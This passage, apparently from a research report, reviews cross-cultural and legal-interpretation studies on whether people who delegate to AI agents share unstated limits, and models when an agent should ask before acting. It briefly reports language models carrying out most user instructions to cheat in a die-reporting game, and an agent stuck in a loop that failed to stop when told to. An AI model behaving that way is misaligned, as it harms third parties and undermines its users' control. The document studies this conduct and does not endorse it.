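None of the 23 categories is specifically about an agent resisting an order to stop. In one paraphrased complaint, an agent stuck in a loop had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. Its user evidently wanted it to stop, and the agent was failing to obey rather than refusing. The lack of a category may mean only that agents seldom refused during those 18 months, or that users described refusals as broken instructions.

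### Students, programmers and Americans

The people in these studies have similar backgrounds, which could make them more likely to agree. Computer science students learn to review changes before making them final, so their wish for a preview may come from their training. They were also writing to a professor, and might not have wanted to preview a message to a flatmate. Most of the Reddit posts came from communities with many programmers, and Mittal and colleagues removed any that weren't in English. In their survey, 45% of participants worked in software engineering and another 32% in research, and two-thirds were between 25 and 34.

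Pochampally and colleagues expect people with less technical experience to want at least as much confirmation as their students did. That is plausible, but they didn't test any less experienced people. Someone who finds computers tiresome might be more nervous about an agent or hand over the whole job to avoid thinking about it. Even among 64 students who answered a screening survey, 42% were comfortable sharing control with an automated system, 33% preferred mostly manual control, and 6% wanted to delegate fully.

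It is much easier to refute universal intentions with a narrow sample than to confirm them. Agreement among 20 students in Virginia is weak evidence of what delegators in Tanzania or Japan intend. But if Americans really are split almost evenly on whether an assistant may share their account credentials, it can't be true that nearly all delegators share an intention about it, whatever people in other countries want.

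## Whether agreement holds across languages and cultures

The studies that come closest to testing agreement across cultures cover between seven and 60 societies, but most of them look at how people treat one another and don't involve machines. In these studies, people were most alike in how they help and question each other, and differed more in how much weight they give to a wrongdoer's reasons.

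### Passing the knife

Asking someone for help is the everyday behaviour closest to delegation. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, studied it in video recordings of more than 350 people at home or in their villages. The recordings covered eight languages: Cha'palaa (Ecuador), English, Italian, Lao, Murrinhpatha (northern Australia), Polish, Russian and Siwu (Ghana). In 41 hours, the researchers found 1,100 moments when one person needed something done at once and another could do it, such as passing a knife or reaching a light switch. That is one every 2.3 minutes.

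The other person helped in 752 cases, refused in 90 and ignored the request in 108. Relatives were no more likely to help than friends and neighbours. Of the 90 people who refused, 67 gave a reason and only six simply said "no", whereas people who helped hardly ever explained why. Rossi and colleagues infer that people in all eight groups expect help with small things and think a refusal needs an excuse.

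The groups differed in smaller ways. The odds that Murrinhpatha speakers would ignore a request were about three times the average, perhaps because ignoring people is an accepted way to deal with persistent demands. English and Italian speakers more often said something like "sure" before helping. The researchers connect this with these speakers' frequent use of questions ("Can you bring me a knife?"), while plain orders ("Bring me a knife") are more common across languages. An agent that took a plain order as urgent or as giving extra permission would therefore misread many people who delegate tasks.

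People asked for help every 1.7 minutes while cooking or doing housework, and every 7.7 minutes while just talking. Once Rossi and colleagues controlled for the activity and the number of people present, language made no significant difference to how often people asked. But the study had only about 14 recordings per language, so it could have missed moderate differences. Universalists expect the same pattern in the limits people set when they delegate, with most of the variation coming from the task.

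The study shows that people nearly everywhere respond to small requests, but it didn't measure whether they responded in the way the asker wanted. The asker was also present and could object within seconds if handed the wrong knife. The researchers left out work meetings and dealings with shop staff, which are more like delegation than a family meal is. They also point out that societies differ appreciably in games where anonymous players share sums of a day's wages or more. The stakes of losing one's backups are closer to those of such games than to those of a small request at a meal.

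### Asking what someone meant

An agent that doesn't understand a request can ask about it, and people seem to do this in much the same way everywhere. For *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (2015), Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues collected 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled trouble with what someone had just said. The cases came from 48.5 hours of conversation in 12 languages, including Argentine Sign Language, from eight families. On average, three types made up 92% of the cases in a language. For the office worker's request, examples of the three would be "Huh?", "Which documents?" and "You mean the ones from before 2020?"

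The questions run from least to most specific, and listeners tended to choose the most specific one they could. They used the least specific type, "Huh?", an estimated 39% of the time in ordinary conditions, 78% when there was noise, and 76% when the listener was busy with something else. The figure fell to between 17% and 20% when a first attempt to clear up the problem had failed. Languages differed in how often their speakers used each type, but the same circumstances shifted the choice in the same direction in all of them. A more specific question takes the listener more effort but saves the speaker some. As a result, the question and answer together were on average about as long as the remark that caused the problem.

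This is good evidence about how an agent should ask for clarification. If the office worker's emails suggest that "old" means before 2020, an agent that asks "What do you mean by old?" leaves her to supply a date that a listener in any of the 12 languages would probably have suggested.

The study by Dingemanse and colleagues is much weaker evidence about when an agent should ask. The people in its conversations asked because they had failed to hear or understand something. An agent that asks whether it may wipe the backups has understood the request but needs permission, and the study did not cover requests for permission. The habit of clearing up misunderstandings may also be weaker in writing, which is how most people instruct agents. According to *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, users widely start these repairs but often leave them uncompleted.

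*Is “Huh?” a Universal Word?* documents a word with roughly the same form and use as "huh?" in 31 languages and attributes the similarity to convergent evolution, in which speakers of unrelated languages arrived at similar words because they had the same problem to solve. People who delegate also share a problem, since none of them can list everything a helper might damage. They could have arrived at similar limits on what a helper may do independently, although a study of one short word can't show that they did.

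### When the letter and the purpose of a rule conflict

Suppose an office has the rule "Delete nothing in the shared folder". An agent that deletes a virus there breaks the rule as written but serves its purpose. An agent could also follow the rule as written and still defeat its purpose by moving a colleague's report to another folder and deleting it there.

Hannikainen and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism*, asked people in 15 countries to decide which acts violated a rule. People mostly went by the rule's literal wording. The strength of this tendency varied markedly between countries, because people differed in how much their moral opinion of an act affected their answer. Legal experts relied on the literal wording more than other people did.

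This is compatible with the agreement among AI researchers that literalism in machines is dangerous, because respondents were judging whether somebody had broken a rule, while a delegator judges whether she got what she wanted. She could accept that the agent with the colleague's report had broken no rule and still be furious with it. To learn about delegation, researchers would have to ask people about instructions they themselves had given.

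Hannikainen and colleagues also had pairs of people play a game in which they gained by coordinating their answers but couldn't communicate. The incentive made them stick more closely to the rule's literal meaning. The researchers' explanation is that people with different moral views may disagree about what a rule's purpose requires but can all see its words. The studies had 5,794 participants, including the experts and the people who played the game.

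If this explanation is right, people from different cultures should agree more about a limit stated in concrete words, such as "delete nothing outside the folder she named", than about one that appeals to a purpose. The result also raises a doubt about Krupka and Weber's method, because paying respondents to match one another's answers may make them seem to interpret instructions more literally than they would if the files were their own.

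Surveys can also find agreement on a principle that people don't expect anyone to follow. In *Are There Cross-Cultural Legal Principles?*, Hannikainen reports on 3,054 people in 11 countries. Some judged whether there could be laws that broke certain principles, for example by applying to past conduct or by being unintelligible, and others judged whether there are such laws. The first group tended to answer that such laws can't exist, and the second that they do. Similarly, a survey about what an agent could properly do might find firm, widespread agreement but reveal little about what people expect of the agent on their own computer.

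### Whether a wrongdoer's reasons matter

Under the definition of intent alignment, an agent that deletes the lease by honest mistake is still aligned. Someone who judges by results may not care much about this distinction. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested how much such distinctions matter to 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were traditional small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders. The other two, Los Angeles and the rural community of Storozhnitsa, were Western.

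Each participant heard four stories, in which someone struck another person, poisoned a village well, stole a bag or broke a food taboo. Some of these people acted on purpose or had a motive, while others acted by accident or had a reason not to do it. Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

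Across all ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were five times as high when the person had acted on purpose or with a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft, seven times for poisoning and 1.5 times for breaking the food taboo. But the effect was largest in the two Western societies, and it was not significant overall among the Himba or in Yasawa, a Pacific society. For theft and poisoning, intent had a large effect in Los Angeles and little or none among the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa.

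In a second set of stories, one person always hit another, sometimes with an excuse. Every society accepted two excuses, self-defence and needing to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Without either excuse, the odds of a harsher judgment were 25 times higher. Insanity and honest mistake softened judgments a lot in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not at all in Yasawa. No society excused an attacker who sincerely believed that hitting a weak man would toughen him up.

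The published estimates show how much of the variation in people's judgments came from each source. The percentages below leave out random noise and the average effect of intent.

| Source of variation | Accidents and intentions | Excuses |
|---|---|---|
| The act or the excuse | 28% | 53% |
| Society, including its interactions | 50% | 19% |
| The individual | 21% | 27% |
| Which of the three ratings | 2% | 1% |

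Culture therefore made a large difference to judgments of accidents and intentions, and a much smaller one to judgments of excuses. The second result supports the universalist view, because conditional limits require people to agree about exceptions. The case of the house-sitter who saws through the panelling to stop a leak rested on a guess about how most people would react. Barrett and colleagues provide some evidence that people in very different societies accept necessity as an excuse, although they tested this with a punch rather than damage to property. If people judge the last excuse the same way for machines, they will probably have little sympathy in any society for an agent that wipes someone's letters because it sincerely believes that she will be happier without them.

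The first result is weaker evidence against universal intentions than it seems, because the participants were assigning blame after the event. An office worker in Los Angeles might forgive an agent's mistake and a delegator in Yasawa might not, but both could have wanted the agent to leave the lease alone.

There is also some doubt about how much societies differ here. If the stories were spread evenly, only about eight people in each society judged each version of each act. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a blog post about the study, criticizes it for serious weaknesses in theory and method. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) suggests another explanation for apparent indifference to intentions. In Madagascar, people think that incest has catastrophic consequences even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to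 repair the damage. Yet Astuti and Bloch find that Malagasy people understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest. They are considering not only who is to blame but also a more troubling question about society as a whole. Similarly, someone who rates an accidental deletion as badly as a deliberate one may be thinking about the lost year of work.

People in Western societies do not always consider reasons either. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* notes that people everywhere judge some matters by acts and outcomes alone. Barrett and colleagues give the example of speeding in Los Angeles.

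How people judge an act may depend on where it happens as well as why. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* tested whether people object less to a wrong if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority considered it acceptable, and found substantial evidence that judgments depend on these local factors. A survey about agents should therefore set its stories where the respondents live, because people in Tanzania may judge an incident in a Leeds office more mildly than the same incident in their own office. If an authority's approval can make an act acceptable, people under different authorities may also agree that an agent should do only what it is authorized to do but disagree about what that includes.

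### Other people's property

The evidence covering the most societies comes from written records. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched an archive of ethnographies for what 60 societies around the world considered morally good. They expected every society to approve of seven kinds of behaviour that help people cooperate. They collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources and found 962 observations of a society treating one of the seven as good or bad, of which 961 treated it as good.

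| Behaviour | Societies, out of 60, with evidence that people consider it good |
|---|---|
| Respecting other people's property | 54 |
| Helping family | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 9 |

Respect for property matters most for delegation. Curry and colleagues defined it to include not damaging other people's things, not using them without permission and not trespassing. This is close to the two limits universalists care about most, which are not destroying things needlessly and not exceeding one's authority. The single exception was also about property. One ethnographer reported that the Chuuk admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone, although seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk record approval of respecting property.

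The low figure for fairness doesn't show that 51 societies oppose it. The definition was narrow, and societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the seven values, so many of the missing values probably just weren't recorded. The high figure for property may be too high, because a bare mention of "property rights" counted as approval. Even if the 54 societies were a random sample, about 5% of all societies could reject respect for property without any of them appearing in the sample.

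The theory allows people to condemn a cooperative act when it gets in the way of some greater form of cooperation, and Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk thief in a similar way. This exception could explain away many counterexamples, and the psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment printed with the paper, is unsure what would falsify the theory. But Curry and colleagues needed the exception for only one of 962 observations, which is more impressive than the theory's flexibility would suggest.

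This result alone isn't enough to establish a claim about agents. A society can approve of respecting property while many of its members don't care, and the records couldn't show such differences. Respect for property also concerns other people's belongings, so it would stop an agent from deleting the colleague's videos but wouldn't help it determine which of her own files the office worker wants to keep. Societies also varied considerably in who could own what, so two of them could both condemn damage to other people's things but disagree about whose things they were. Neither truth-telling nor keeping secrets was among the seven behaviours, so the result doesn't support the limits on false reports and disclosure.

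Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly people held each value, but they had the impression that societies ranked the values differently. Some put family before the group, and others did the reverse. Such rankings matter for an agent when two limits conflict, for example when it can protect a relative's privacy only by misleading her employer.

### Assistants in Indian and British homes

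Researchers who study AI tend to stress the differences. For *From Rights to Rites*, Vishwarupe, Fléchais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, developers and researchers who worked on smart-home products at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, mostly in India and the UK. The "rights" in the title are company policies and legal duties, and the "rites" are a household's norms of care, privacy, hierarchy and respect.

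The interviewees described systems that worked as designed and still offended people. They thought a household could see the same behaviour as care or interference, depending on the context, and that cultural variation made universal rules prone to fail. One said their team followed European data protection law but softened the tone of the required announcements, because "ethics should still feel polite". Reviewing earlier research, Vishwarupe and colleagues add that unrequested help may seem attentive to people in collectivist settings and invasive to people in more individualist ones.

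If they are right, cultures may disagree about side effects. An assistant might notice that an elderly man hasn't got up and phone his daughter without being asked. One family might welcome the call and another resent it. But the interviews can't show how often such disagreement occurs, because the researchers didn't interview people as householders or measure differences between Indian and British users. The contrast between collectivist and individualist homes is part of the study's background, not its results.

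Although the designers interviewed expected households to disagree about the right action, they described similar ways to stop automation from eroding people's control. They relied on limited delegation, reversible actions and explicit permission, which universalists also recommend. One said that a system shouldn't become more independent without letting people say no. This evidence is only suggestive, since all the interviewees worked for three large companies with well-developed safety policies.

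To compare householders' expectations across countries, researchers would have to ask them to judge the same actions by the same agent. Niszczota and Antoniou's experiments in Britain and the US don't allow this comparison, because participants in the two countries played different games.

### The same order, different strengths

These studies give little support to strict universals. Even a request for a knife can go unanswered, and an excuse that works in Los Angeles can fail in Yasawa. The studies also can't confirm the kind of statistical universal that delegation requires, because most report averages or count societies, and none measures what share of people in each society want a given limit on an agent.

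These findings fit best with conditional universals that rank things, like those that did well in Verkerk and colleagues' tests of grammar. In all 12 languages, speakers are more likely to say "Huh?" when there is noise, though their baseline rates differ. In all ten societies, people consider a fire a better excuse for hitting someone than a sincere but unusual moral belief, though the size of the difference varies. People seem to agree more readily on which of two things is worse than on how bad either is.

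A simple model shows what this would mean for an agent. Let $h(x)$ be how bad an action $x$ is on a scale common to everyone, and suppose that people in culture $c$ mind it to the degree

$$m_c(x) = a_c + b_c\,h(x), \qquad b_c \ge 0$$

Here $a_c$ is how much people mind interference in general and $b_c$ is how sharply they distinguish between actions. Suppose $h$ is 0 for archiving a file, 5 for emptying the recycle bin and 10 for wiping the backups. In a culture with $a = 10$ and $b = 8$, people's ratings of how much they mind these actions are 10, 50 and 90. With $a = 20$ and $b = 2$, the ratings are 20, 30 and 40. People in both cultures rank the actions in the same order. But if they want an agent to ask before any action rated above 35, people in the first culture want it to ask before emptying the bin or wiping the backups, while people in the second want it to ask only before wiping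 the backups.

A designer who knew the order could use it across cultures and would only need to find out how far down the list each group wants the agent to ask questions. But in some cultures $b_c$ may be zero, which means people mind all three actions equally, much as intent made no significant overall difference to judgments in Yasawa. Knowing the order would not help the agent there.

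## Whether people intend what they say they intend

A designer who ranks actions by how much people mind them has to rely on what people say. Even sincere answers can mislead the designer, because two people may use the same word for different wishes.

### What people mean by truthfulness

Hardly anyone opposes truthfulness. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) studied 1,500 answers to an open-ended question in PRISM, an existing survey of English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Respondents wrote two to five sentences about how an AI model should always behave, whatever the task. The question comes close to asking people to write out a shared core themselves.

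One researcher coded all the answers against a list of about fifty values, recording whether each person asked for a value, rejected it or had mixed feelings about it. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was only moderate (average kappa 0.49), apparently because they understood some labels differently, though each applied them consistently. The table shows some of the counts.

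| Value | Asked for it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Friendly help | 348 | 8 | 6 |
| Keeping people safe | 319 | 10 | 0 |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Guardrails on content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Privacy | 30 | 7 | 4 |
| Influencing users' opinions | 12 | 5 | 265 |

49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, and nobody rejected it. No other value was requested by more than a quarter of respondents. These figures may understate how many people hold each value, because the answers averaged only 40 words and people tend to leave out what seems obvious. For example, only 30 of the 1,500 respondents asked for privacy, but many of the others would surely mind if an agent passed on their medical letters.

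People meant different things by the word, which is a bigger problem for universalists. Most respondents asked only for facts or accuracy. Some wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide, while others wanted it to rely on experts, reputable sources or peer-reviewed science. A few wanted it to tell them unpopular things that they thought political correctness suppressed. Suppose two people each ask an agent to summarise the evidence on a vaccine. One wants the expert consensus and the other wants the views that experts reject, and each would call the other's summary dishonest. In one PRISM conversation, a user dismissed accurate replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda.

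This supports the critics' complaint that people agree on words more than on content. But the limit the universalist proposes is narrower, since it only requires the agent to report truthfully what it did. Whether the agent erased the lease doesn't depend on which experts the office worker trusts.

People can still disagree about what counts as a false report. *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) describes an experiment in which the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked 67 people to judge short stories about lying. Everyone agreed that Moe lied when he ate a cake and denied it. In another story, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week. She answers that he has been ill for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him the night before. Asked whether she had lied, 27% of people said yes, 63% said no and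 10% couldn't decide. An agent that has erased the lease could mislead the office worker in the same way by telling her that her backups ran normally last night. She could forbid this answer with the instruction "never mislead me", but not with "never say anything false".

Respondents in PRISM also often separated what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request. One wanted no abusive language "unless expressly requested". The question invited them to describe how behaviour should vary with context, so fewer might have made the distinction unprompted. The distinction matters because universalists make claims only about defaults. If a survey asks whether an agent may erase files without checking, Ann may say no because she imagines having given no instruction about it. Ben may say yes because he imagines having told the agent to go ahead. They appear to disagree but want the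 same default. Researchers can avoid this by stating in the question that the delegator has said nothing on the point.

### How obvious an intention feels

People who use a word differently often don't realise it. Solan and colleagues tested this with insurance terms that had divided the courts. They approached 120 people queuing at a concession stand in a park, and each person read one of two stories. In one, workers fall ill after breathing contaminated sand, and their employer's insurance has a clause about "pollution". In the other, builders set off dynamite that damages a house a quarter of a mile away, and the policy has a clause about "earth movement".

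Participants said whether pollution or earth movement had caused the damage, estimated how many people out of 100 would agree with them, and said how confident they were. For half of them, a "yes" meant that the insurer had to pay, and for the other half it meant that the insurer didn't. This made no significant difference, so people weren't simply siding against insurance companies. Solan and colleagues then gave the stories to 64 judges at a conference. The table leaves out participants who couldn't decide.

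| Group and clause | Answer | Share who gave it | Share they expected to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | Yes | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| Laypeople, pollution | No | 41.7% | 63.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | Yes | 40.0% | 67.4% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | No | 40.0% | 63.1% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12.1% | 69.5% |
| Judges, pollution | No | 60.6% | 68.8% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 22.6% | 71.0% |
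| Judges, earth movement | No | 71.0% | 72.5% |

People on both sides of each question thought they were in the majority. Psychologists call this *false consensus bias*. Of the 60 laypeople who read about pollution, 54 were at least moderately confident in their answer. Knowing about the bias may not help, since Solan and colleagues cite an experiment in which people warned about it showed it just as strongly.

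These guesses are less foolish than they look. Suppose someone has no idea what share $p$ of people would answer as she does, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her own answer is one piece of evidence about $p$. After taking it into account, she should expect the share who agree with her to be

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p \cdot p \, dp}{\int_0^1 p \, dp} = \frac{1/3}{1/2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

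The laypeople's guesses were close to this figure. So a person who relies on her own reaction might reasonably expect about two-thirds of people to share it, but she would expect the same whether the true figure was 98% or 40%. For example, on earth movement, judges in the majority expected 72.5% of judges to agree with them, which was nearly right. Judges in the minority expected 71%, which was almost 50 points too high.

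Arguments for universal intentions often rely on such reactions. Yudkowsky counts on every reader to see why blowing up the building is a bad way to rescue someone, and it seems obvious that a carer should tell the ambulance crew about her employer's pills. Both reactions may well be nearly universal, but the fact that they feel obvious is not good evidence that they are. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's benchmark, the same doubt applies to the expert reviewers' sense of what users expect.

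Solan and colleagues chose their stories because courts had disagreed about such cases. When they tried clear-cut ones, such as radioactive sludge in drinking water, 92% of people gave the expected answer. A larger replication, *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, found the bias again, but agreement and the size of the bias both varied considerably between items, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Universalists can therefore still be right about ordinary errands, but they have to count people's answers to find out which errands are ordinary.

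### Settling a meaning by survey

*Interpreting Contracts via Surveys and Experiments* (Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz, 2017) proposes that when the parties dispute a contract's meaning, the court should survey a large representative sample and adopt the meaning that a majority supports. Ben-Shahar and Strahilevitz tried this on five real cases.

*How To Interpret A Contract?* (Ben-Shahar, Strahilevitz and colleagues, 2018) includes survey results on a court case about a plane that crashed in international waters on its way from New York to Puerto Rico. The insurance covered only losses "within" the United States, its territories, Canada or Mexico. Of 1,000 respondents, 51% thought the policy didn't cover the crash and 26% thought it did. The trial court had agreed with the larger group, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

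Another case concerned a woman whose neighbours paid her to look after their son at her house, where he had an accident. Her insurance policy excluded "business pursuits", but the exclusion didn't apply to activities that ordinarily go with non-business ones. In the survey, 47% of respondents thought the policy didn't cover the accident and 34% thought it did. Without the exception, 58% thought it didn't and 28% thought it did. A designer could test the wording of a limit this way before building it into an agent.

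A court has to decide for one side, so it may reasonably follow a majority of 51%. An agent can also ask or leave the file alone, so a designer needs much wider agreement before letting it act on the most common reading. Ben-Shahar and colleagues would treat a term as ambiguous if no reading was clearly the most common. For an agent, that would often be the most useful result, because it would show where to ask.

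Respondents may also misunderstand the text they read. Schwarcz (2026) compared people's general beliefs about homeowners' insurance with their beliefs after reading extracts from the most widely used policy. The extracts improved their understanding only moderately in some scenarios and made it worse in others. Respondents could similarly misunderstand a survey about a long list of limits.

### Cheating through a vague instruction

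People who delegate may also give instructions that conflict with the limits they say they have. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which people report die rolls for money. Every participant saw the same ten rolls and earned one cent for each 1 they reported, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six. Reporting the rolls honestly earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

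In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reports to a simple program, and each group instructed it in a different way:

| How participants made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for what to report for each number | about 75% |
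| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat by rule, participants had to write something like "if the roll is 1, report 6". With the dial, they just had to ask for profit, although the program could raise it only by misreporting. The second study had 801 participants, and those in the last three groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

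The 15% figure may exaggerate how much the dial increased cheating. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Someone who moved it a single notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues measured the size of the reports instead of sorting people into categories, and when they relabelled the ends of the dial, so the dial probably did lead to more cheating.

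If the groups were alike, and everyone who would have written a dishonest rule would also have set a dishonest dial, then roughly 25% of people would cheat even if they had to spell it out, another 60% would cheat only with the dial, and 15% wouldn't cheat either way. An office worker who tells her agent "I need 60 gigabytes by tonight, and I don't mind how" is giving it something like the dial, without telling it to delete her colleague's videos.

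Most people now instruct agents in ordinary language, which can be explicit or vague. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a language model. The participants classified 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, about the same share as with written rules. Independent readers put the share at 40%, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes one participant who told the machine to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad."

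A human assistant might ignore a hint like that. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, though they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 60% to 95%, depending on the task. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. But a delegator used to human assistants may have counted on her assistant to have scruples without asking for them.

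The game is also limited because participants could gain at most 25 cents, at the expense of researchers they would never meet. A fourth study used a tax game in which undeclared income meant less money for the Red Cross. People intended machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents to declare 85%. Delegation can also improve behaviour, as *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports for a game where group members must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

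### Intending, tolerating or not wanting to know

Universalists might want to add "act honestly towards everyone, not only the delegator" to the shared core. Whether the dial results rule this out depends on what people intended when they turned the dial.

Some people may have worked out that the program could earn more only by misreporting, and intended it to do so. For them, "act honestly" would not be an unstated intention. They would still want the program to be honest with them, since they need to know how much it earned.

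Others may have merely tolerated the cheating. They wanted more money and would have been content to get it honestly, but didn't mind getting it dishonestly. This is just as damaging to the universalist claim, because people who tolerate cheating haven't set a limit that rules it out. But the two attitudes give an agent different reasons, since an honest agent would fail someone who intended the cheating but give someone who only tolerated it little to complain about.

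A third possibility is that people avoided knowing about the cheating. Köbis and colleagues think that a vague instruction makes cheating feel less wrong because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest. Such a person cares about honesty, or she would have no reason to avoid knowing. But she would rather not have a truthful report of what the agent did, so her attitude counts more against truthful reporting, which is already on the universalist's list of limits, than against "act honestly".

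The experiments don't show which attitude was most common. A separate group mostly predicted correctly how the program would behave after training on each set of examples, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the cheating in that condition. In a supplementary study, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports, and they preferred dishonest agents. That looks more like intending or tolerating than like avoiding knowledge. But 60% of people apparently cheated only when they didn't have to state it explicitly, which suggests avoidance. Köbis and colleagues also asked participants about guilt and other moral emotions, but found no clear pattern.

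Researchers could tell the attitudes apart by letting participants see the agent's draft reports for free and change the setting before the agent submits them. They would show the drafts to half the participants automatically and let the rest choose whether to look.

| Attitude | Given the choice, do they look? | If the draft is honest | If the draft is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends the cheating | Yes | Ask for more profit | Submit it |
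| Tolerates it | Some do | Submit it | Submit it |
| Avoids knowing | No | Submit it | Correct it, if made to look |

### What people would intend on reflection

Universalists can reply that their claim is about considered intentions, the ones people would hold after seeing what the agent was about to do and thinking it over, not about whatever a person happens to do with a dial. Delegators may share such an intention even if many of them act against it, just as the diner who wants a vegetarian lunch in the morning still wants it in some sense when she orders a hamburger at noon.

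Results from Köbis and colleagues might support this. After doing the task themselves and delegating it, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. People were also far more honest when they reported their own rolls. But participants may have preferred to do the task themselves simply because typing in ten numbers is hardly more work than writing instructions.

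The reply can become impossible to refute, because if people still choose to cheat after thinking about it, a universalist can always say that they haven't thought enough. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what counts as consideration. For example, participants could set the dial, wait a day and then see each roll next to the number the program plans to report. They would read one short argument for honesty and one for taking the money, because people often change their answers when they hear only one side. They could then revise the setting in private, with real pay at stake.

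Honest participants have to get the same chance to revise, with a reminder of the 25 cents they are giving up. Otherwise the study could record movement only towards honesty. If as many people move one way as the other, reflection isn't leading them to a shared intention. With 15% honest at the start and a threshold of 95%, the share $r$ of cheats who would have to change their minds is given by

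$$0.15 + 0.85\,r \ge 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \ge 0.94$$

and it would be higher if any honest participants started to cheat. This seems unlikely for the die game. About a quarter of the people who wrote rules cheated even though they had specified the false reports themselves, although they hadn't waited a day or read any arguments.

Researchers could also offer participants a way to commit in advance. The day before the game, participants could pay one cent for a program whose dial has no profit settings. Someone who pays shows that she considers those settings a temptation and cares enough to remove them. Refusing to pay is harder to interpret, because someone who trusts herself not to use the settings has no need to remove them.

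The universalist view may hold up better for limits that protect the delegator's own interests. In the die game, breaking the limit benefits the delegator and harms someone else, as when an agent deletes a colleague's videos. An office worker gains nothing by being vague about her own backups and has no motive to avoid finding out whether they still exist. Researchers could test this by giving people the same dial, marked from "be careful" to "free as much space as possible", and having the agent delete the participant's own work in half the trials and a stranger's in the rest.

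## How disagreement complicates the specification of an agent

Designers have to decide what an agent does about the recycle bin before anyone has run these experiments. They have four options, all of which get harder when people disagree: give every agent the same default, have the agent ask, let it learn what each delegator wants, or fix some limits that no delegator can lift.

### A default that nobody wants

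Suppose an agent can free up space by emptying the recycle bin, deleting duplicate files or moving old files to online storage. Ann, Ben and Cara each rule out two of these methods.

| | Don't empty the bin | Don't erase duplicates | Don't move files online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cara | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose three people want an agent to free up space by one of three methods, and each person allows a different method and forbids the other two. Two of the three people want each limit, so a designer who follows the majority builds in all three limits, and the agent can't free up any space. Nobody wanted that result, since each person had left one method open. Theorists of group decisions call this the discursive dilemma. A larger survey wouldn't help if people divided in the same proportions. Having the three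 people vote on the method instead of the limits would produce a tie, with one vote for each method.

If the designer asks people to choose between complete sets of limits, even the most popular set may have few supporters, because ten yes-or-no limits make 1,024 possible sets. If 80% of people want each limit, independently of the others, only about 11% want all ten, which is the most common set. If the agent follows that set, the effect on everyone else depends on which limits they reject. An unwanted limit might delay one person by a minute with an unnecessary question but prevent another from getting an urgent job done.

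Designers can also let people change the default. This helps people who know what they want changed, but a delegator who has never thought about online storage is unlikely to look for the setting.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asks doesn't have to guess whether it is working for Ann, Ben or Cara. Let $p$ be the chance that this delegator differs from what the agent is about to assume, $L$ the loss if she does, and $c$ the cost of interrupting her. If she answers correctly, asking is worthwhile when

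$$pL > c$$

Suppose interrupting the user causes her a loss of 2, and there is a 5% chance that her intention differs from the one the agent assumes. If a wrong assumption would cause her a loss of 200, the expected loss from going ahead without asking is 10, so the agent should ask. If it would cause her a loss of 20, the expected loss is 1, so the agent should go ahead.

The rule also shows how much agreement a designer needs before letting an agent skip the question. The share of people who agree with the assumption has to be at least $1 - c/L$:

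| Loss if the assumption is wrong | Agreement needed to skip the question |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 200 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 99.98% |

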